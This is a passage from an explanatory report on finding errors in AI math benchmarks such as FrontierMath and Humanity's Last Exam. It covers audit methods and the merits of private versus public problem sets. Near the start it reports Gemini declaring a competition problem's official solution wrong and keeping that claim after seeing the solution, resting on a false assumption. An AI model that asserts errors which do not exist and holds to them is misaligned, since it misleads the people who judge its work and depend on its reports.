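Models can also report errors that do not exist. A Hungarian competition problem asks whether a grasshopper can visit every positive integer exactly once while making a jump of every positive integer length exactly once. A reader of the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gave the problem to Gemini, which answered that this was impossible and that the official solution was wrong, and kept that answer even after seeing the solution. Its argument falsely assumed that the visited points must fill the number line at a steady rate.

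The grasshopper can in fact reach every integer and use every jump length exactly once. From any position, it jumps far beyond all earlier points, then back to the smallest integer it has missed. It then jumps far out again and moves forward by the smallest length it has not used. The long jumps can always be longer than any before, so no length repeats, and repeating these four jumps eventually covers every integer and every length. An adjudicator has to check the model's argument line by line, because a confident, detailed objection can rest on one false step.

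An auditor can reduce these biases by using models from several developers and examining every item that any model fails, plus a random sample of the items that all the models pass. The experts who repair an item should solve it before they see the models' answers. The final report should name the models, so that readers can check whether those models gained unusually from the corrections.

### Whether private problems hide errors

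Outsiders, including FutureHouse, Alibaba and the team behind the October recheck, found many of the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public. They could not do the same for FrontierMath because Epoch AI needs OpenAI's permission to share most of the problems. Its owner's review revealed the benchmark's large error rate about 19 months after release.

Publishing a problem does not guarantee that anyone will check it closely. The same forum post, from early 2025, describes a meaningless formula in the first of FrontierMath's public sample problems, on Artin's conjecture about primitive roots. The post's author noticed it in five minutes, but apparently nobody had reported it in the four months since publication. The problem's author agreed that the formula was nonsense but thought the word was too strong for the whole problem, because models seemed to have understood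 the intended question. PLD1, the other public problem with a known misstatement, belonged to a set dated February 2025. Epoch AI corrected it eleven months later, although the models' answers already contained evidence of the misstatement.

The objection to private sets is therefore partly right. Secrecy keeps out readers who might find errors, and it prevents anyone from checking the owner's claim that an audit was thorough. But most readers of public problems do not solve them, and publishing all of FrontierMath would have let developers train on it. In a reply to the post, Elliot Glazer, then Epoch AI's lead mathematician, doubted that the secrecy was worth the effort of explaining the benchmark without showing it. He suggested releasing perhaps 30 new problems at a time, testing all the models at once and then publishing everything.

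The owner of a private benchmark could pay mathematicians who did not help write the problems to solve a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the error rate they find. It could also publish the problems it removes, since they are no longer useful as tests. Publishing the 12 problems that Epoch AI dropped from FrontierMath would help mathematicians judge what the audit counted as an error, although OpenAI would have to agree to release any that it owns.
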